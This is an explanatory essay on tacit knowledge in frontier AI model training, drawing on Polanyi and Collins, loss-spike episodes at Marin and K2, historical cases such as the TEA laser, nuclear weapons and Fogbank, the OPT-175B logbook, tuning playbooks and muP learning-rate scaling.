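# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI development and what happens when it moves to machines

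## What tacit knowledge is and where it enters the building of a frontier model

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses in practice but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in crafts, medicine and laboratory science. It matters in AI because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, depend on the skill of their staff as well as on codified knowledge. Codified knowledge is text, code, formulas and data that others can use without meeting whoever produced them. Staff at these labs now pass much of their work to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.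 People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

An episode from the summer of 2025 shows the kind of skill at issue. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, was training one with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training shows the model text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next fragment. On a healthy run the loss falls more or less smoothly, but on this one it kept jumping up and coming back down. Some outsiders who saw the curve thought the run was doomed, some hedged, and a few whom the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine. The team's own experience also suggested that a spike does no harm if the loss quickly returns to its earlier path, so they kept going, with extra monitoring and a few safeguards.

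Near step 80,000, Marin's engineers saw a tiny spike in the loss, which they called the Bad Spike. The loss did not settle back to its earlier level afterwards, and the engineer who wrote up the episode did not know why. The team tried skipping the step where the spike occurred. They rebuilt the internal records of the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, and then tried a different optimizer. None of these fixes worked for long. The spikes stopped when the team added QK-Norm, a change to the model's architecture that rescales some of the quantities in its attention mechanism, the part that relates each piece of text to the others. Other labs had reported that QK-Norm helped, and Marin's engineers had known about it from the start, but they had left it out because their trial runs at other sizes went smoothly without it.

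How much of the progress in AI depends on this kind of judgement? Can agents acquire it? If they do, will the people who hand over the work still understand it well enough to oversee it or take it back?

### Polanyi's idea and Collins's three kinds

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* begins from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He had explained the mechanism a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Polanyi called the attention to the whole "focal" and the reliance on its parts "subsidiary". He held that nobody can treat the same part in both ways at once, which is why a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi accepted that study can identify some of the parts and that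 this helps in training, but the learner then has to put them back together.

He thought diagnosis has the same structure. A medical student can memorise symptoms from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose a patient. The essay *Tacit knowledge* (2009) retells his example of a trainee who at first sees only patches of light and dark in a chest X-ray, and later learns to see a lung with a tumour.

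A loss curve is a similar object, and engineers have tried to write down how to read one. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a guide illustrated from real runs, separates spikes that recover fast, spikes that recover slowly and spikes that never fully recover. The engineer on duty can be certain which kind a spike is only after the outcome is known, but has to choose what to do before then. In one run in the guide, the loss of a 104-billion-parameter model spiked, began to recover and then diverged. Polanyi called rules of this sort maxims in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage that *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces. He wrote that they guide someone who already has the practical knowledge but "cannot replace this knowledge".

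The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a laser, thought Polanyi's term covered too much. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says it stays unspoken simply because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. During the trouble at Marin, a short tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini was enough to pass such knowledge from one team to another. The tip was to skip any abnormally large update, a method already in the code of OLMo, another open model.

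Somatic tacit knowledge is what a trained body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Machine learning has no good example. The closest is perhaps an experienced engineer's ability to spot an unhealthy training curve at a glance, but calling that somatic is a stretch because the task doesn't require a particular kind of body. Collins also holds that somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, so classifying the engineer's skill as somatic partly assumes that a machine can have it too.

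Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. Language is the standard example. Another is riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires knowing what other road users expect. Collins analysed the work of a master baker and concluded that machines could take over much of it, but not the judgement of how much a loaf can acceptably vary. Machine learning researchers have comparable standards for what counts as a fair comparison, a convincing improvement or a tolerable spike, though the community that looked over Marin's curve had clearly not settled the last of these.

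The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to the learner because each requires spending time with someone who has the knowledge. A newcomer who had to learn something from a colleague therefore cannot tell from that alone whether anyone could have written it down.

### Tacit, secret, undocumented, not understood

For AI, it is better to distinguish secrets from tacit knowledge, although Collins counts them as relational tacit knowledge. A trade secret is something its owners could write down, and often have, but withhold from outsiders. A thief or a departing employee can take it in a file, and a security team can try to stop them. Stealing or protecting a secret this way has little to do with skill that its holder cannot put into words.

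Undocumented knowledge is knowledge that people could easily state and are not hiding, but have not written down. At about step 56,400 of a training run, the engineers at Marin lowered the limit on the size of the gradient, the signal that drives each parameter change, from 1.0 to 0.2. Anyone on the team could have told a visitor about the change, but it became useful to strangers only when the team published it in a table of settings. Many runs must contain dozens of such changes that are never published because engineers lack the time or a reason to write them down.

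There are also things about training that nobody knows. The Marin team concluded that the model's attention mechanism caused the trouble, since changing it fixed the problem. But they noted that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so part of the explanation is still missing. Engineers can also have a written rule for a problem without knowing its cause. Under one popular rule, they drop any batch of data whose loss lies more than seven standard deviations from recent values and restore the optimizer's earlier state. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that when this rule was tested on a small model, the spikes came back later, and suggests that the rule treats a symptom. Sometimes the cause is found. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token (a word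 or fragment of a word) repeated throughout. The developers checked that the effect was negligible and continued training without removing the bad data.

The largest case of ignorance is the trained model itself. Its parameters are recorded exactly in a file that can be copied perfectly, but nobody can fully explain why the model behaves as it does. Human experts cannot pass on an explanation they do not have, so when an agent fails to learn something from them, the reason may only be that they do not know it either.

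### Know-how in the six phases of the work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modeled on the database economists use to describe American jobs, divides the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence notes in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six openly documented models, that developers rarely release the decisions behind their models. Most of the detail below therefore comes from that team and from Marin, and frontier labs may well do some of these things differently.

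**Deciding** what to work on, what to continue and how to allocate computing power takes research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing, which results to trust and when to give up. Epoch AI split the tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely than the rest because people disagree about them. The engineers at Marin used this taste when they stopped patching the run and changed the architecture, and again when they dropped the alternative optimizer, which might have worked with more tuning.

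**Design.** Designers turn the chosen idea into a specification, including the hyperparameters. These are settings that people choose rather than ones the model learns, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change. Full-scale trials cost too much, so designers extrapolate from smaller ones, and much of the skill lies in knowing how far to trust them. Marin's trial runs went smoothly, which misled the team about QK-Norm. The K2 Team faced the same risk with its training data. Instead of relying on an experienced guess, the team fitted a trend, which predicted that the mixture that did best in runs with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. *K2-Horizon* reports that this prediction reversed the decision.

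**Build.** Engineers write the code and assemble the datasets. Their know-how is largely knowing where to look for faults. Marin's mathematics data accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The engineers later corrected the script to leave those questions out, but the computing cluster kept using an older stored copy of the data.

A training run happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and gains most of its knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers need to monitor both stages. For example, when the K2 Team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to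 alternate mathematics with coding.

For pretraining, *K2-Horizon* describes a program that checks the recent loss every thirty minutes. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the program restarts the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This handles ordinary spikes. But late in the first phase of training the largest model, the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times and got past the same stretch only after it went back to an earlier checkpoint. The team had deliberately left out a guard against such loops, since repeated failure at one point is the signal for an engineer to decide how far back to go.

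**Analyze.** The Marin team diagnosed two training problems, each after someone judged an anomaly worth investigating. The first was contaminated data. Training on test questions should raise a model's score, but the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model under the standard wording of the questions and much better under another wording. This sensitivity to wording made the team suspicious. At about the same time, the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text did not change. The engineers inferred that the data had changed, not the model, and found that a shuffling method that used little compute was feeding the model runs of related text. Both problems disappeared with cleaner data and a better shuffle.

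**Communicate.** Researchers report findings, give feedback and record decisions, which may or may not pass on their know-how to other people. Readers of a published result still have to judge whether it applies to them. Marin's engineers, for example, had read about QK-Norm, and one of them wrote afterwards that they knew it was a good idea but thought they didn't need it.

### Whether all of it could be written down

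Economists have tended to be suspicious of the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), which they called a skeptical economist's guide to the subject, Cowan, David and Foray argued that knowledge often stays tacit because of the cost of codifying it. People codify knowledge when the benefit justifies the expense, and much of what seems inexpressible is knowledge that nobody has yet had reason to express.

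The monitoring of training runs fits this fairly well. For its previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team had already turned a judgement into a threshold. It ignored narrow spikes but returned to an earlier checkpoint after wide ones, because it had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance. The largest of the newer models needed forty such returns during pretraining. At that rate, a written rule soon saves the effort it took to write, and agents that can act on written rules should make writing them even more worthwhile.

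Polanyi would answer that someone still has to apply the rule. He argued that every explicit statement has to be understood by someone, and that "all understanding is tacit". The K2 Team's monitor, for example, uses fixed loss thresholds suited to one run, and *K2-Horizon* warns that they need retuning if the range of the loss shifts. Another rule could specify when to retune, but somebody would then have to judge when that rule applied. Collins is more moderate. He thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but sees no foreseeable way to do so with collective knowledge, though he says this is not a prophecy.

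The economists may be right about most individual items, and Polanyi may be right that something is always left over. How much is left over is partly an empirical question, and Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to it in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They took 2.8 million texts that people had judged, for instance by accepting a conference paper or merging a piece of code. They then predicted the judgements in three ways: with programs that check the text, with those programs plus written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. People could put at least 85 percent of the preference into words in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 percent in peer review, fiction and humour. The share they could not put into words grew with the number of judges, which is consistent with Collins's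 idea of collective tacit knowledge, although Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this share consists of tacit knowledge.

The model trained directly on examples did better even though nobody had supplied the missing criteria. If research know-how behaves like these preferences, agents might acquire some of it without anyone writing it down. It would then be stored in a model's parameters, and the staff responsible for the work could not learn it by reading the agent's instructions.

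## Historical case studies: know-how passed between laboratories and lost by them

Sociologists studied how laboratories pick up unwritten know-how from one another decades before anyone could ask the same question about machines. Their cases come from physics and weapons work, where a copy usually either works or doesn't, so it is easy to see when the know-how did not transfer.

### Copying a laser

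In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. The gas needs an even electrical discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem early in 1968 and announced its laser two years later, after the work was declassified. The device became known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. It cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

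Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, by asking at each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a literature search turned up no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later went to the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on.

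Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

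Even after visiting a successful laboratory, physicists often failed to build a working laser and visited again, because their hosts did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example. The circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to the top electrode. A physicist working only from the diagram would probably put this heavy component on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. The lead would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) too high, for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

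Laboratories in contact could also pass on mistakes. One shared equations for its electrodes' shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

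The British universities rarely exchanged information because they saw one another as competitors. Some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough for someone else to build the device. Some of what the papers left out was therefore secret rather than tacit. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group following it still began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. When he wrote, Collins did not yet know whether the group's laser would work.

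He also acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case. The field was so new that few people had learned its skills as students, and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus.

### Trust in a measurement

Collins found a second case among physicists who wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how long it rings after being struck. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match this, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

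Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. He left a crystal behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions without coming close to the Russian result. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. "Occasionally you meet somebody and you just know," the group's leader told Collins. In June 1999 the Russian returned with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

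The visitor taught the Glasgow physicists much about how to spend their time. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. For exploratory runs, he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the wait. He also used a much shorter suspension, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The thread needed a trace of grease, which could be applied by drawing the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear, though some people's skin was too dry. Above all, the group learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after the readings seemed to have settled.

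Collins concluded that trust can come before a successful repetition and help to produce it, since people who doubt a result give up sooner. But the physicists had good reason to be trusting, because in this experiment it is easy to lose energy by accident and hard to add any, so mistakes nearly always make the value too low. In machine learning, mistakes can easily make a result look better than it is, as when test questions leak into the training data, so trusting a colleague's number is riskier.

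Personal contact was not strictly necessary either. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how hard a result was to get, including how many months and runs it took at first and how many it takes now, so that readers without a colleague to visit would at least know how long to persist.

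### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

In both of these cases somebody still had the skill and could demonstrate it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen if nobody practised a skill for a generation or two. In a 1995 article, also in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on judgement that passes from person to person. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, later generations would have the documents without the judgement, and would in a sense have to invent the weapons again. They therefore disputed the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is public.

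"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" cites the original project at Los Alamos as its first evidence. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, and much of their work was practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

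MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers used simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but said that even these left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the explosive yield, and they relied on experience to judge which outputs to believe. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, working alongside senior designers who reviewed every proposal. One designer had tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook and failed. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, by one estimate.

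Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to say that no document or program could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but pointed out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computing specialists did not claim the programs were enough.

The third kind of evidence was the record of later weapons programmes, for which they compiled approximate dates.

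| Programme | Work began | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded notes |

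All the later atomic bomb programmes took longer than the first, including the Soviet and British ones, which set out to copy an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for seventy people, and an official questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British knew what the parts of the bomb were but often didn't know how to make them. They never found a way to stop their explosive charges shrinking unevenly in the mould, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

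Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s, tested whether money could replace experience. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software, and had still not built a bomb by 1991. Inspectors found that it was short of skilled people, but it was also short of bomb material because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981. The dates in the table can't be used to calculate how much delay missing know-how caused, because each country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, usually a far bigger job than designing the weapon, and the countries differed in money and urgency.

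The Soviet Union, France and China built nuclear weapons without much personal contact with earlier designers, which is an obvious objection to the idea that know-how has to be passed on in person. The first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have worked. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had the worst start, even though its staff could read the Los Alamos documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, but it had deliberately chosen a different design.

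Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts a more direct test that Livermore ran later. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. But they only had to produce it on paper, and most of the trouble in the real programmes came in making the parts.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted much of this objection. Anyone who tries again knows that the task is possible, which the first designers did not. Related industries, such as nuclear power, keep some of the same skills alive, and a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had worked on. Their remaining argument is mainly that a state could rebuild the know-how, but would probably need years and a large staff, and other countries might notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear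 Disarmament* (2023) also gives the loss of tacit knowledge a limited role, as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions.

### Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The government decided in 2000 to resume production so that it could refurbish the warheads. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the process, according to a Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

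The agency saw the danger and made a sensible plan, described in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. It would build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only late in the process. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. The agency spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

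The technical cause was an impurity. The new team had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the material, but according to an essay on the blog Nintil, nobody on the original team had known that the impurity mattered. Fogbank is often cited as a case of lost tacit knowledge, but interviewing the original workers before they retired would not have recovered this part of it, because they had never understood it. Keeping the old production line running might well have preserved the impurity without anyone knowing.

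Forgetting only partly explains the $69 million. GAO concluded that the agency might have avoided the delay and the extra cost if it had followed its own plan. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis also wrote in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009) that the agency had managed production badly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that people had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for building new warheads, and that the agency recovered the knowledge once it made a real effort.

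### How an organisation loses know-how

These cases suggest that organisations begin to lose know-how when the people who can do the work leave or stop doing it, usually because the work isn't needed for the moment. Nobody decides to discard the knowledge. A production line closes or a testing programme pauses, some staff retire or move to other jobs, and those who stay get out of practice.

The documentation that remains has gaps, because people write instructions for colleagues who already know the routine and who supply whatever is missing without noticing. In one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documents for nuclear weapons have "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and workers in the plants learn to bridge the gaps. A good interviewer can draw out a step that an expert did not think to mention. But Collins points out that experts also do things without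 knowing that they matter, and people may discover such an omission only when someone does the job differently and fails.

Until then the organisation has little reason to suspect a problem, because its files look as complete as before. Its confidence may even grow. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958, and older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people relied on simulation programs more during the pause and trusted them more. Some senior staff left near the end of the pause. One interviewee recalled of the programs that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

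Someone then has to rediscover the missing knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time, although knowing that success is possible helps. The result may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to judge. Designers who replace an old component with a newly made one have to decide whether the two are alike enough, and each year fewer of them have seen a full test. The weapons laboratories are still working on the problem, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing, preserving and sharing knowledge.

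### From warheads to software

Case studies like these can show how capable people with good documents sometimes fail because the documents leave something out, but they cannot show how often this happens. Fogbank is famous because it went wrong, and nobody writes an article about a factory that remakes a material at the first attempt after a twenty-year break. Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it suited his argument. Because cases are selected this way, collecting more of them would not produce an estimate of how much AI progress depends on tacit knowledge.

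There are also reasons to expect less trouble with software. An engineer can copy code exactly, including the details whose importance nobody has noticed. If Fogbank had been a program, a copy would have included the impurity. Small experiments are also easier to repeat. A machine learning researcher who doubts a result can often repeat the experiment the same day with one setting changed, and can run many variations at once, whereas the Glasgow physicists had to rehang a crystal and pump out a chamber each time.

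These advantages are smaller for a frontier lab. A copied program behaves the same way only while everything around it stays the same, and labs keep changing their chips, software libraries and data. Full-scale training runs are too expensive to repeat casually, and small ones can mislead, as Marin's did.

The weapons laboratories are a useful comparison because much of their work was already done in software. A new designer could run the same simulation programs as a veteran, but still needed years to learn when not to trust the results.

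Agents complicate the comparison because they are software. If an agent acquires this kind of judgement, a lab can copy it along with the rest of the model and keep it after researchers retire. But the researchers could still lose their own know-how the way the weapons laboratories did. They would stop doing the work themselves and get out of practice or leave, while the agents kept producing results and the records looked complete. The lab might not discover what its staff had forgotten until they had to work without the agents.

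## Training logs and published recipes: how much know-how has been written down

Some engineers have published the documents they wrote while training large models. The best-known early example comes from Meta, which trained a model called OPT-175B at the end of 2021. Meta wanted it to match GPT-3, a model of the same size that OpenAI had described but not released for download. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, together with a 114-page logbook the engineers kept during the work.

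### The OPT-175B logbook

Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the project in a workshop talk, and Teague (2022) took notes on it in *Has It Trained Yet?*. The team had five engineers and about 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do the training, for three months. They calculated that the run needed 33 days of continuous computing. The run lasted from 5 November to 6 January, and the reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that the job was running for 52 to 59 percent of that time.

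Broken machines caused many of the interruptions. One log entry, quoted in the university course chapter *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, reads "We need to swap out 68". When a machine failed and the run did not restart by itself, the engineers ran diagnostic tests, took the suspect machines out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint. They estimated that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The cloud provider once accidentally deleted the whole cluster while trying to add spare machines, according to an entry quoted in a forum thread started by the user nharada. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones.

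Recovering from failures during a training run was fairly easy to codify, because much the same steps worked each time. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Failures interrupted that run 419 times in 54 days, and software handled nearly all of them. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) covers how to survive such failures in a lecture.

Unstable loss was harder to deal with. The engineers stored the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small gradients round to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a scaling factor, which it cuts whenever the resulting gradients become too large to represent. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero and the values in the model's final layer to surge.

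They used the pattern to choose which earlier checkpoint to restart from with a lower learning rate. They looked for one where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the final layer's values would fall instead of growing without limit. They could read the scaling factor off a chart, but presumably had to restart the run to find out whether the values would fall. Other remedies worked less well. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor let the run recover from some divergences but not others.

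The team also had to decide when to give up on a whole configuration. Teague's notes mention about ten false starts in the first month, some of them ruined by a bug in the code that splits the model across GPUs. The eleventh attempt was the first at full scale and used the team's best guesses for the settings. The engineers saw serious problems in its metrics, ended it and started a twelfth with different settings. They also changed the limit on gradients, the activation function (a small formula applied inside each layer) and the way the model represents word order during this period. With so many changes close together, a reader of the log can't be sure which ones helped.

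Zhang told the workshop that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. She explained in the abstract of a later talk that the team had too little computing time to test every choice (Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*).

Not all of this is tacit knowledge. People who argue about a learning rate put at least some of their reasons into words, even if nobody writes them all down. Some of the difficulty may also have come from not knowing something that others knew. The team had overlooked an alternative 16-bit format, bfloat16, and an audience member remarked that the format they had used was known to cause instability. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which a short conversation before the run might have supplied.

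### Playbooks and open releases

Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (January 2023) tried to turn such experience into general advice. Its introduction describes "an astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in getting neural networks to work well, and criticises papers for glossing over the process to present a cleaner story.

The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* gives some advice that is close to a recipe. It recommends choosing a batch size, the number of examples the model processes at each step, that keeps the chips fully busy. Engineers can check this by measuring how many examples the chips process per second. The playbook also recommends retuning most other hyperparameters after changing the batch size, especially the learning rate and the regularization, which limits how much the model memorises its training data. Otherwise, an engineer who compares two batch sizes at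 a single learning rate may only learn which one happens to suit that rate.

Google's researchers said they did not know the optimal recipe, and used a robot emoji to mark topics that needed more research. They had not realised how many such topics there were until they tried to write the playbook. Writing down know-how can therefore expose questions that experienced people have been answering by habit. Teachers have since adopted the procedure, for instance in the lecture notes *A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models*.

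*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, covers the whole process of building a language model. Its method relies on ablations, small trials in which engineers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. It advises readers to start from an established baseline, test modifications before relying on them and estimate what the trials will cost. But the early chapters consist mostly of questions, such as why a team needs to train a model at all and whether there is a gap it could fill. These questions matter because following the advice on ablations doesn't ensure that anyone needs the resulting model.

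The introduction also warns that published reports "only show what worked". They leave out, for example, a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model across chips. Meta's engineers had lost time to a bug in the same kind of code four years earlier.

By 2026 some teams were publishing almost everything a computer can store. The physicists Collins studied had nothing comparable when they tried to copy a laser. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with its data, code and training logs. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, goes further in some respects and is perhaps the fullest release of the year. It includes 386 saved training states, the order in which the models saw the data, and the configuration of every run in the paper, including some whose weights the team did not release. Anyone with enough computing power can resume training from any of the saved states.

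A configuration file gives the learning rate but not the reason for choosing it. Marin's public records are more useful for learning why choices were made. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with short conclusions, including unsuccessful ones. For example, the team tried adding reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange late in training and found no major improvement from any of them.

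Marin's engineers also carried lessons from one run to the next. Late in the training of their 8-billion-parameter model, the loss began to rise. In Marin's *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, they traced the rise to the output layer, whose weights had grown very large and were interacting badly with a low learning rate. Adding z-loss, a small penalty that restrains the model's raw output scores, fixed the problem in a short test and then in a full run. They used z-loss throughout the 32-billion-parameter run, so nobody had to diagnose the fault again.

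A clear written conclusion doesn't always settle what to do. In an experiment on learning-rate schedules, Marin's team found that a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, worked best, and that WSD, which holds the rate constant for a long stretch before lowering it, "isn't terrible". They still used a WSD-style schedule for the larger model. This was probably sensible, because WSD doesn't require a team to fix the length of the run in advance, as cosine does, but somebody had to decide that this flexibility was worth a slightly worse result.

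### How learning rates became a formula

Engineers have long known that larger models usually need lower learning rates, but they often had to find the right rate by trial and error or copy it from someone else. Meta's team largely followed the published settings for GPT-3. For PaLM, Google's engineers had to adapt a rate from a model with 62 billion parameters to one with 540 billion.

Yang and colleagues' *Tensor Programs V* (2022) replaced much of this guesswork with mathematics. Their method, maximal update parametrization (μP), deals with a model's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next.

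Each unit in a hidden layer, which sits between the model's input and output, takes *n* inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows only as the square root of *n*. Engineers compensate by giving wider layers smaller initial weights.

The changes that training makes to the weights do not cancel in this way. If the unit's output should be higher, training raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones, so every change pushes the output up. The total effect grows in proportion to *n*. Real training averages over many examples, so the changes are less aligned, but the effect still grows roughly with width.

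Under Adam, the most widely used optimizer, the size of each change is easy to estimate. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. If *n* weights each move by the learning rate η and all push the same way, the output changes by about *n* × η, multiplied by the typical size of an input. To keep this change constant as the model gets wider, the learning rate for hidden layers has to shrink as one over the width:

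new rate = old rate × (old width ÷ new width)

Suppose engineers find that a learning rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256. A model with a width of 8,192 is 32 times wider, so its rate should be 0.01 ÷ 32, or about 0.0003. If they kept the rate at 0.01, each step would change a unit's output about 32 times as much as in the small model, and training would probably become unstable.

With μP, a team can use little compute to tune a small model, then transfer the settings to a large one without tuning the large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on machine translation, language models and image classification, and released a software package for it. Engineers can use the package without understanding the derivation behind it.

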